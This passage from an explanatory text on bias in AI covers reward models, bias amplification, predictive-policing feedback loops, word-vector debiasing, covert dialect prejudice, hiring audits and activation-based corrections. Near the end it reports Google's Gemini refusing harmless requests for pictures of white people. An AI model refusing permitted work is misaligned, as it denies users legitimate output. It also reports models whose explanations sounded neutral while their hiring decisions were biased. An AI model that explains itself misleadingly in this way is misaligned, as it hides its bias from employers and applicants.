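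The reward model also scored an answer higher when it was paired with the prompt the chatbot had written it for. For example, an answer written for the "male" prompt gained more from that prompt than an answer written for the other prompt did. This difference doesn't cancel out, so training would reward the chatbot for tailoring its answers to a person's race or sex. Reward models for image generators can have worse effects. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that using their scores to improve pictures made the generators sexualise women more than men and reinforced gender and racial stereotypes.

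### What comes from the raters and what from the text

Raters are not the only source of bias in a reward model, which usually starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models differed in the same way.

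The ratings could not explain the gap, because it also appeared when the researchers trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on identical ratings. They varied the number of ratings from 13,000 to 106,000 and found that more ratings narrowed the gap, with about 100,000 removing most of it. But models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 ratings. There was also a large gap between two models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 ratings, possibly because their training method preserved more of the original language model.

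More data of the same kind therefore helps here, unlike in the hospital and tweet cases, because the labels are not the source of the unwanted pattern. But extra ratings replace the text's influence with the raters', which is an improvement only if the raters' judgements are better.

Christian and colleagues studied values rather than stereotypes, so their results don't show how much of Skywork-8B's preference for gender stereotypes came from its raters. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the family of the original language model was a better predictor than the RewardBench score of how well a reward model avoided racial and religious stereotypes. This suggests that the language model's training text affects stereotypes too. A developer could separate the influence of the text from that of the ratings by training different language models on the same ratings, and then training one language model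 on ratings from different groups of people.

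## Why models and feedback exaggerate the pattern

A model that learns a stereotype from text, pictures or labels may link a group to a trait more strongly than its training data do. Researchers call this amplification. The hiring classifier, for example, turned the managers' preference for men into a rule that accepted no women.

### Guessing when the picture is unclear

A classifier that must give one answer, and has only a 60-40 split to go on, gives the more common answer every time, which turns the split into 100-0. Usually it has some other evidence, and the exaggeration is smaller. Suppose a program labels the cook in each of 100 photographs "woman" or "man". Sixty of the cooks are women and 40 are men, and half the photographs of each are too dark to show which. The program labels the 50 clear photographs correctly. It labels all 50 dark ones "woman", because most of the cooks are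 women, and gets 30 right and 20 wrong. Its output therefore contains 80 women and 20 men.

The program could have kept the 60-40 split by labelling a random 60 per cent of the dark photographs "woman", but it would have made about 24 mistakes instead of 20. Training for accuracy therefore favours the exaggerated answer. According to *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018), amplification may be unavoidable even for the best possible classifier if the features predict the category less well than the categories' overall frequencies do. Like the hiring classifier, such a classifier has no statistical bias. A program could avoid the exaggeration if it were able to answer "60 per cent likely to be a woman".

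### Cooking, ovens and keyboards

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured amplification in programs that label both the contents of a picture and the gender of the person in it. One of the datasets used, imSitu, shows people doing 212 activities. Men were the cooks in 33 per cent of the cooking pictures in the training set, but in only 16 per cent of the program's predictions for new pictures. Men's share of "serving" fell from 40 to 12 per cent, while their share of "tuning" rose from 88 to 100 per cent.

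For each activity, the researchers calculated how much the majority gender's share grew between the training pictures and the predictions. The average increase was 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 points for 66 kinds of object in a second collection, COCO. Where one gender had more than 70 per cent of the training pictures, the increases were larger, at 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects. But only 46 per cent of the activities showed any increase, and in the rest the majority gender's share stayed the same or fell.

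Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this measure. Men make up about 71 per cent of the people in the COCO collection but appear in only 56 per cent of the pictures that show an oven, so ovens are linked with women. The measure treats ovens as a male object because men appear in more than half of those pictures. When the program exaggerated the link between ovens and women, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

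The measure also can't show which guess caused the problem. Men's share of the keyboard pictures rose from 70 per cent in the data to 83 per cent in the predictions. The program might have reported too many keyboards near men, or too many men near keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky's replacement keeps these apart by comparing each prediction with the true labels:

gender to object: P(predicted object | actual gender) − P(actual object | actual gender)

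object to gender: P(predicted gender | actual object) − P(actual gender | actual object)

Here P(x | y) is the share of pictures with y that also have x. If a gender and an object appear together more often than chance would suggest, an increase in this share counts as amplification, and if they appear together less often, a decrease does. The final score is the average over all pairs. In pictures with keyboards, the program labelled 78 per cent of the people as men when the true figure was 70 per cent, but it reported keyboards in only 0.20 per cent of the pictures of men when the true figure was 0.32 per cent, so the amplification was in its guesses about gender.

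Overall, the program labelled 75.6 per cent of people as men, when the correct figure was 71.2. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted its threshold to correct this, amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Most of the amplification in COCO therefore came from the threshold, which a developer could change in minutes. This doesn't explain the cooking result, which came from a different collection and program.

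In another test, the researchers covered up the people in the pictures. Object-to-gender amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the program had to infer gender from the surroundings, as it did with the dark photographs. Gender-to-object amplification, which had been close to zero, became slightly negative.

### When amplification grows or vanishes

Real photographs contain too many clues for researchers to control, so Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created an artificial case in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They randomly divided the kinds of object in standard picture collections into two classes, then inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. The inverted and normal pictures were the two "groups". In one version, they inverted 20 per cent of the pictures in one class and 80 per cent in the other, which made inversion a good but imperfect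 clue to the class.

Neural networks trained on such data amplified the link between inversion and the class. Amplification did not occur when inversion was unrelated to the class, because there was no link to exaggerate. On the simplest pictures, it also did not occur when inversion predicted the class perfectly, because the link could not become any stronger.

Amplification was greatest early in training, when the networks relied on inversion because it was easy to detect, and it declined as they learned to recognise the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the networks predicted inversion and the objects defined the groups, the networks weakened the link early in training. Blending two pictures, one for the class and one for the group, gave a similar result. The networks weakened the link when the class was easier to see and amplified it when the group was clearly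 easier to see.

If this holds for photographs of people, amplification should be common where a person's apparent gender is easier to recognise than the program's target, such as a spatula in the person's hand. Developers can't do much about that. They can choose the size of the network and the length of training, but the effects aren't simple. The smallest and largest networks amplified more than those in between. Amplification was lower with very small or very large training sets than with medium ones. One setting that minimised amplification was not the one that gave the best accuracy.

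Whether a model appears to amplify bias can depend on the comparison. Wang and Russakovsky had FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, choose pronouns for people in various occupations, then compared the same choices with three baselines. The amplification score was 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 (barely distinguishable from zero) against Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text, and −0.125 against US employment figures for 2016. The model generally preferred "he", even though the last score was negative. This preference exaggerated men's share of some jobs and reduced women's share of others, and the effects on the score roughly cancelled out.

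A model that doesn't amplify bias can still be unfair. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that removing amplification only brings bias back to its level in the training set. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in the COMPAS scores, despite a large gap in false positives between racial groups.

### When the record exaggerates the world

A model can match its training data exactly and still mislead if the data exaggerate differences between groups. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) tested for this using age, which has a true value that researchers can check. According to the US census, men and women in the workforce do not differ systematically in age. But in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women were consistently younger than men. Among celebrities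 whose ages were on record, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men in pictures from the film database IMDb, and 5.4 years younger in Google Images.

Celebrities aren't typical workers, so pictures of ordinary occupations are a better test. In the production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year that Guilbeault and colleagues examined, but Google's pictures showed the men as older. Jussim's evidence that many stereotypes are accurate on average doesn't extend to this one.

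The same association appeared in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social roles more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. In June 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for people in 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

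ChatGPT then scored the résumés out of 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women, though young women scored higher than young men. The effects were small, with ten extra years of age adding about 0.4 points on average, which would matter only if an employer were choosing between nearly identical applicants. The model used, GPT-4o mini, is much older than OpenAI's current models.

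Guilbeault and colleagues describe these results as algorithmic amplification, but they compared ChatGPT with the workforce, not with its training data, which OpenAI has not published. If the age gap in the training data was more than 1.6 years, ChatGPT reduced the gap.

### Two areas and a thousand patrols

Exaggeration can also grow over time if a model's output affects the data it is later trained on. Crawford calls this feedback loop a self-reinforcing discrimination machine. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crimes to suggest where officers should patrol. Those records include crimes that officers found because they were already patrolling the area.

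Suppose a city has two areas. A patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11 per cent chance in area B, and residents report no crimes. The police make 1,000 patrols a month and at first divide them equally between the areas. After that, a program divides the patrols in proportion to the crimes recorded in each area the month before.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
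|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 49 | 10 | 990 | 1 | 109 |

In the second month, the division of patrols matches the true crime rates, because both areas had the same number of patrols in the first month. From then on, the program treats the results of extra patrols in B as evidence of extra crime. After four years, nearly all the patrols go to B, although crime is only 10% more common there.

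If the crime rates in A and B were equal, the program would never correct an uneven initial split of patrols. With 700 patrols in A and 300 in B, each with a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime, officers would record 70 crimes in A and 30 in B, and the program would repeat the split every month.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for a program that keeps every record. With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the program eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. If the program in the example began with 100 recorded crimes in each area and never discarded any, it would take more than two centuries to send B twice as many patrols as A. The loop is much faster when the program uses only recent records.

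Ensign and colleagues also ran their model on drug crime figures from Oakland, California. Police had recorded 87 times as many incidents in one area as in another (609 against 7), although estimated drug use there was only 1.6 times as high. That area should have received 61 per cent of the patrols, but the simulation converged on sending every patrol there.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because they also come from areas without patrols. If the program gave half its weight to these reports, and the reports matched the true crime rates, area A would get 46.4 per cent of the patrols in the long run under Ensign and colleagues' formula, close to the correct 47.6. But residents of some areas report a smaller share of the crimes they suffer, so the program would send those areas too few patrols.

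The program could also divide the number of crimes found in each area by the number of patrols sent there. In month 13, 242 patrols in A found 24 crimes and 758 patrols in B found 83, which gives the true rates of 10 and 11 per cent. Ensign and colleagues' correction has the same effect by discarding a larger share of the crimes that officers find in heavily patrolled areas.

### From simulation to the street

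Lum and Isaac tested the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing program, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). The algorithm adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks so that each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk at that place. Given Oakland's drug-crime records, it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey-based estimates of drug use were roughly equal. Lum and Isaac then simulated feedback by assuming that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the program sent them, and the predicted gap between targeted areas and the rest grew wider. No officers followed the predictions in practice.

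The Markup (2021), a news organisation, obtained 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had made for 38 US cities and counties. The most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had larger shares of Black and Latino residents than the surrounding jurisdictions. This is good evidence of unequal targeting, but not of a feedback loop, because in the 11 police departments that released arrest data, arrests in the targeted areas were just as frequent on days when PredPol had not predicted a crime there. Hardly any department disclosed whether its officers followed the predictions, so officers may often have ignored them.

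In a Los Angeles trial between 2011 and 2013, officers received a daily patrol map made by either PredPol's forecasting method or a human analyst, chosen at random. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of the people arrested. The software was therefore no worse than the analysts on this measure, but the analysts might have been biased themselves. The trial didn't test for a long-term loop, and it covered burglaries and car crimes, which victims usually report. The Markup notes that PredPol's founders took part in the research.

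In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied a US jurisdiction where the police changed the list of crimes that PredPol used in its predictions. After the change, the software still calculated the old target areas but no longer sent them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime. They also seemed to increase recorded traffic incidents, and they widened the gap in traffic arrests between Black and white people.

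These results suggest that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. When patrols prevent burglaries, fewer enter the record and the program sends fewer patrols next time, but when patrols uncover traffic offences, more enter the record and the program sends more. In the Oakland simulations, patrols uncover crime but never prevent it, so the simulations describe drug offences better than burglaries.

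Police can create feedback loops without sophisticated software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found similar loops in ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing at first, but its bias grew faster. When the simulation used all crime records from 2018 and 2019, PredPol's predictive method sent more and more officers to white neighbourhoods. A loop can therefore strengthen a pattern in the records that doesn't match the usual stereotype.

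### Learning from the output

A feedback loop can also pass through people's beliefs. Guilbeault and colleagues ran an experiment with 459 Americans. Some searched Google Images for pictures of occupations and uploaded one of each, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Compared with the control group, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower, and those who had uploaded a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher.

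The control group already believed that people in occupations they associated with women were 2.15 years younger. Searching for pictures widened this gap by 0.84 years. Some of the effect may come from how people chose their pictures, since someone who thinks of librarians as young women might pick a picture to match. Participants also gave their estimates immediately after searching, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

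Models can also learn from other models' output. Suppose human writers call a librarian "she" 60 per cent of the time, and a model that always chooses the likelier word writes "she" every time. A second model trained only on the first one's text would have no examples of male librarians. If half of its training text came from people, "she" would appear in 80 per cent of the examples, and would stay at 80 per cent for later models trained on the same mixture. If the first model instead chose each word at random according to its probability, the figure would stay near 60 per cent.

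## What happens when developers try to remove a stereotype

Researchers have tried to remove stereotypes while leaving the rest of the model working, in word vectors, chatbots and language models that screen job applicants. Many of these corrections work on the test they were designed for, but their effect on other tests is less predictable.

### Subtracting gender from a word

A program can solve analogies by subtracting word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. "Man" minus "woman" gives nearly the same result as "king" minus "queen", so man is to king as woman is to queen. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues reported in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that in vectors made from Google News, "man" minus "woman" is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They had a program find 150 pairs of words that differ in the way "she" and "he"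 do, and asked ten people about each pair. At least five of the ten judged 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon.

The same subtraction suggests a remedy. If the difference between "woman" and "man" is a direction that represents gender, a developer can remove the part of any other word's vector that lies along it. With g for this direction, scaled to a length of 1, the new vector for a word w is

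w − (w · g)g

In the earlier table of counts near "she", "he" and "work", the vector for "woman" was (9, 2, 6) and the one for "man" was (2, 9, 6). Their difference is (7, −7, 0), so removing the gender direction replaces each of a word's first two counts with their average. "Nurse" changes from (6, 2, 9) to (4, 4, 9). Its cosine with "woman" falls from 0.93 to 0.84, and its cosine with "man" rises from 0.69 to 0.84. "Surgeon" also becomes (4, 4, 9), so a program could no longer tell the two jobs apart. The Google News vectors have 300 numbers each, which leaves many other differences between words.

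Bolukbasi and colleagues used the gender direction that best fitted ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he" and "mother" and "father", because such pairs don't all differ in exactly the same direction. They removed it from every word except those that refer to one gender by definition, such as "queen". They then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" until a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both. This can erase useful distinctions, such as the fact that English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, so the researchers also offered a gentler version for such cases.

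The method reduced gender bias in word vectors by its developers' measures, and the vectors still did well on standard tests. But developers must first decide which associations with gender are legitimate. The vectors for "queen" and "nurse" are both associated with women, and removing that association from both would damage the meaning of "queen".

### What remained in the vectors

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether the correction had removed the gender associations. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards women before the correction and the 500 that had leaned most towards men, and had a program sort the corrected vectors into two groups by similarity. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it predict the original lean of 4,000 others. They repeated both tests on a second method, which trains new vectors with most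 of the gender information in one number that the developer then discards. Guessing would be right half the time on either test.

| Method of correction | Sorting, before | Sorting, after | Prediction, before | Prediction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the gender direction (Bolukbasi and colleagues) | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Confining gender to one number | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

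The groups remain because words with the same stereotype also resemble each other in other ways. Suppose the small table had another column for how often each word appears near "caring", with a 6 for "nurse" and "nanny" and a 0 for "surgeon" and "captain". If "woman" and "man" had equal counts, removing the gender direction would not change this column, so the four jobs would still fall into the same two groups. In the real corrected vectors, "nurse" was no longer closer to words for women than to words for men, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

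Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this problem and called it indirect bias. They ranked occupations along a line from "softball" to "football", and "receptionist" was among the five closest to the "softball" end. They attributed to gender 67 per cent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After the correction, "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress" were no longer among the five closest, and "infielder" and "major leaguer" were. The correction removed some indirect bias, though Gonen and Goldberg's results suggest a lot remained.

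Their figures may overstate how much of the gender association was stereotype. The words that leaned most towards men included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", while those that leaned most towards women included "bra" and "breastfeeding". A program could separate many of these by topic, and nobody would want a correction to make "training camp" similar to "breastfeeding". But a classifier trained on prejudiced hiring decisions can still harm job applicants by using a topic as a proxy for gender, as the one in the hiring example did with a women's college.

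### Open and covert stereotypes

Training on human ratings can discourage a chatbot from making racist statements. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this training also changes a model's judgements when nobody mentions race. The researchers gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English. In some tests, they matched the tweets by meaning, pairing "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" with "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The models then completed a sentence about what a person who says this tends to be, and the researchers compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". They also asked the models explicitly about African Americans.

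The two approaches gave opposite results for GPT-4. It most strongly associated African Americans with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", but speakers of the dialect with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Hofmann and colleagues call the first kind of stereotype overt and the second covert. On average, the covert stereotypes were more negative than any psychologists recorded in a series of surveys of Americans beginning in 1933. Further tests with Appalachian English and with text containing errors indicated that the models weren't just reacting to non-standard writing.

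*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), a preprint of the study, reports imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When the researchers specified that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of the first group and 22.8 per cent of the second. The figures show that dialect can affect a decision, but they don't measure how large the effect would be in practice, because no court decides cases like this.

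To find the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The average for the covert stereotypes was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, which is not a detectable difference. Larger models had weaker overt stereotypes than smaller models but stronger covert stereotypes.

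Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism. The figures fit a simpler description, in which the training improved answers about a named group but not answers about an unnamed speaker. The comparison also involves only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways. Still, a developer who tested only answers about named groups would have recorded a large improvement and missed the bias that hadn't changed.

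An earlier attempt to clean up the data may be one source of the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that the filters developers apply to training text disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major collections. A filter that removes a lot of ordinary writing in the dialect along with insults could leave a model with few examples of everyday writing in the dialect.

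### Associations in models that pass the usual tests

The association test for word vectors requires access to the vectors, which companies often keep private. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that needs only a chatbot's answers. The model receives a list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and writes one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. For each of the two sets of words, the test measures the share that got the stereotyped name. The score is the sum of the two shares minus 1. If Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. A score of 1 means that every word followed the stereotype, and random answers average 0.

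Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes, using more than 33,000 prompts, and found significant bias on 19 of them. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". The score exaggerates weak associations, because a model that always picks the slightly more likely name will sort every word the same way, just as a classifier can turn a 60-40 split into 100-0. "Black" and "white" are also colours with a long history of figurative use unrelated to people.

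A second test measured the models' decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one as an executive and the other as a secretary. It tended to recommend the white candidate as the executive. It also tended to choose Ben to lead a management workshop and Julia to lead a wedding workshop. The eight models' decisions were significantly biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than their word associations. Most of these biases disadvantaged the marginalised group, but the models favoured gay candidates.

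In the preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), researchers had GPT-4 do the association task and the decision task in one conversation. Each one-point increase in the association score went with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. This doesn't prove that the associations caused the decisions, since a model that has just sorted words by stereotype may continue that pattern in its next answers. GPT-4 discriminated less when the researchers asked it yes-or-no questions about one person at a time.

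### What a BBQ score predicts

GPT-4 had done very well on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a standard test of stereotypes. Its questions describe two people from different groups and ask, for example, which of them did something wrong. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose an option such as "not enough info". In the other version it does, and the right answer may go against the stereotype. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98 per cent of the ambiguous questions.

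Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported BBQ results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. A model that answered "not enough info" to everything would score 100 per cent on the ambiguous questions and look perfectly fair, but it would fail every question in the other version. Both scores are therefore needed to show that a model uses the evidence it has.

Even two good scores may not predict how a model treats people, because many real tasks require a choice, as when an employer has to fill a vacancy. GPT-4 avoided the stereotype when it could answer that nobody could tell, but followed it when it had to assign each job to one candidate. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found a similar split in seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. The models showed no bias against transgender people when asked directly, but in word associations they usually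 paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

BBQ is still useful for detecting a model that makes negative assumptions about a group without evidence, but a developer who wants to know whether a model will rank applicants fairly should test it on that task.

### Retests on newer models

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word association test on models from four companies. They used the 15 stereotypes that had previously produced consistent bias and ran each test 50 times, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

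| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because the same model gave both sets of answers, whereas OpenAI's figures come from two different models. Reasoning did not weaken the models' associations with neutral words, such as "cause", that tend to appear in unpleasant contexts, so it did not weaken associations in general. Perhaps reasoning lets a model recognise a social stereotype and apply what it learned in later training about avoiding one. That would also explain why the effect depends on the company, though Apsel and Jones didn't test this directly.

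*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found even higher scores for Straattaal, a Dutch street language that young people of many backgrounds use. Models matched words from Straattaal and standard Dutch with names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 0.80 for linking Straattaal with the names of people from migrant families, while the smaller Qwen3-30B had little bias. These scores are hard to interpret as prejudice, because a model that had simply learned who tends to speak Straattaal would also get a high score.

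The effects of dialect have also persisted. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) had three models choose whether the writer of a sentence was a software engineer or a janitor. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of 15 sentences in African American English and 8 of 15 in standard English. It also described the writer as "lazy" 10 times for the dialect and 3 times for standard English. This is weak evidence because there were only 15 pairs of sentences, and the pairs don't match perfectly. In one pair, one writer is "exhausted" and the other "tired as hell", so the model may have reacted partly to the swearing.

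In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three older models, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B, rate each tweet in 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated the standard English version better than the dialect version, and the difference grew when the two versions were presented together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52 per cent larger side by side. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that comparisons bring out more bias than separate judgements.

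Naming the dialect did not make the models more careful, and in side-by-side comparisons it increased the differences for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Hofmann and colleagues had found more favourable answers when they named African Americans, but developers may have trained their models to be careful only about the names of racial groups, not those of dialects.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by training Llama to give both dialect versions of a tweet the same ratings. When it rated tweets separately, the difference shrank for half of the traits but grew for some others. The results were even less consistent when it compared tweets side by side. Ullasci and colleagues had more success with a procedure that drafts an answer, criticises it and then revises it. This reduced the bias in all three of their models, which they measured with another language model.

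### Hiring audits that point the other way

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment to 14 language models, using about 6,000 real American job advertisements. It created 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except for their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. Each model read one application at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview.

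The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names. In 953 of 24,024 pairs it accepted only the white applicant, and in 443 only the Black one, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. A field experiment with 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no detectable gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women. The largest gender gap was 5.8 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no detectable gap by race or gender.

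Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old preference and then brought it closer to zero. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't compare any model before and after such training, and their only example of the old preference is GPT-3.5-turbo. They object to a preference in either direction, since an applicant rejected because of a white or male name is also treated unequally.

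Models can show more bias when a task is more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had little bias in simple hiring tests when the instructions warned against discrimination. They then kept the warning but added details such as the employer's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. This produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

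The models were also biased when Karvonen and Marks replaced the names on résumés with a less direct clue, membership of a college alumni group. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard University or Morehouse College) or not (Georgetown or Emory University). The models' explanations for their decisions sounded neutral, so an employer who read them would not have noticed the bias.

### Why the audits disagree

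Other studies find that models still disadvantage Black applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises an audit by An and colleagues that used more than 360,000 randomised résumés. Models including GPT-4o gave lower scores to Black men but higher scores to Black women. The paper also describes a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which a vector-based résumé search system favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of comparisons.

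Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers group people. Suppose a model scores Black women two points above white women and Black men two points below white men. An audit with equal numbers of men and women would report no racial gap, although race affected every score.

The type of system also matters. Wilson and Caliskan's system ranked résumés by the similarity of their vectors, while Gao and colleagues asked chatbots for an answer. Training a chatbot to give fairer answers may not change how a separate search system arranges its vectors.

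Even within one study, which gender a model favours can depend on the decision researchers ask it to make. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models received résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. They rated the women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man. A company could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the model's bias depending on whether it checked only hiring rates or only salaries.

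Bai and colleagues had candidates compete for jobs of different status, executive and secretary, whereas Gao and colleagues' applicants each needed only a "yes". Names are also a more obvious signal for developers to test for than dialect. The same model could therefore prefer a Black name on a résumé and mark down a cover letter written in African American English. Gao and colleagues also turned reasoning off where they could, so their results may not apply to a company that leaves it on.

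### Removing race and gender inside a language model

Karvonen and Marks tried a correction similar to the one for word vectors. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. The researchers compared the average activations for text about Black and white people to find a direction for race, and did the same with text about women and men to find one for gender. They then moved every applicant's activations to the midpoint along each direction. If the average position along the race direction were 10 for white applicants and 4 for Black applicants, they would set every applicant's position to 7.

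They found the directions using artificial examples, then applied the correction to real résumés. The correction reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only hint of an applicant's race was their college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5 per cent for two of the models, and by 1 to 3.7 per cent for the Gemma 3 models.

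Gonen and Goldberg's objection might still apply, because a classifier could recover an applicant's race from other parts of the activations. But Karvonen and Marks measured the decisions, which matter more to applicants than whether the information remains in the model. The correction is a practical reason to treat some biases as faults that engineers can fix. It requires access to a model's internal numbers, though, so an employer that rents a closed model cannot use it. An employer that can use it also has to decide that equal interview rates for matched résumés are the right goal.

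### Google's pictures of people

Google's attempt to correct for stereotypes in its Gemini chatbot affected even requests with a specific historical setting. In February 2024, users found that when asked for German soldiers of 1943, Gemini drew Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also drew America's founding fathers as people of various races and refused some harmless requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people that month and began restoring the feature in August with a newer model.

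Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the program to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Showing a range made sense for a request such as "a nurse", since image generators often draw only women and many different people would fit the request. But a request for German soldiers of 1943 refers to a specific historical group, and applying the same correction to it makes the images factually wrong.

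### How much comes from the data

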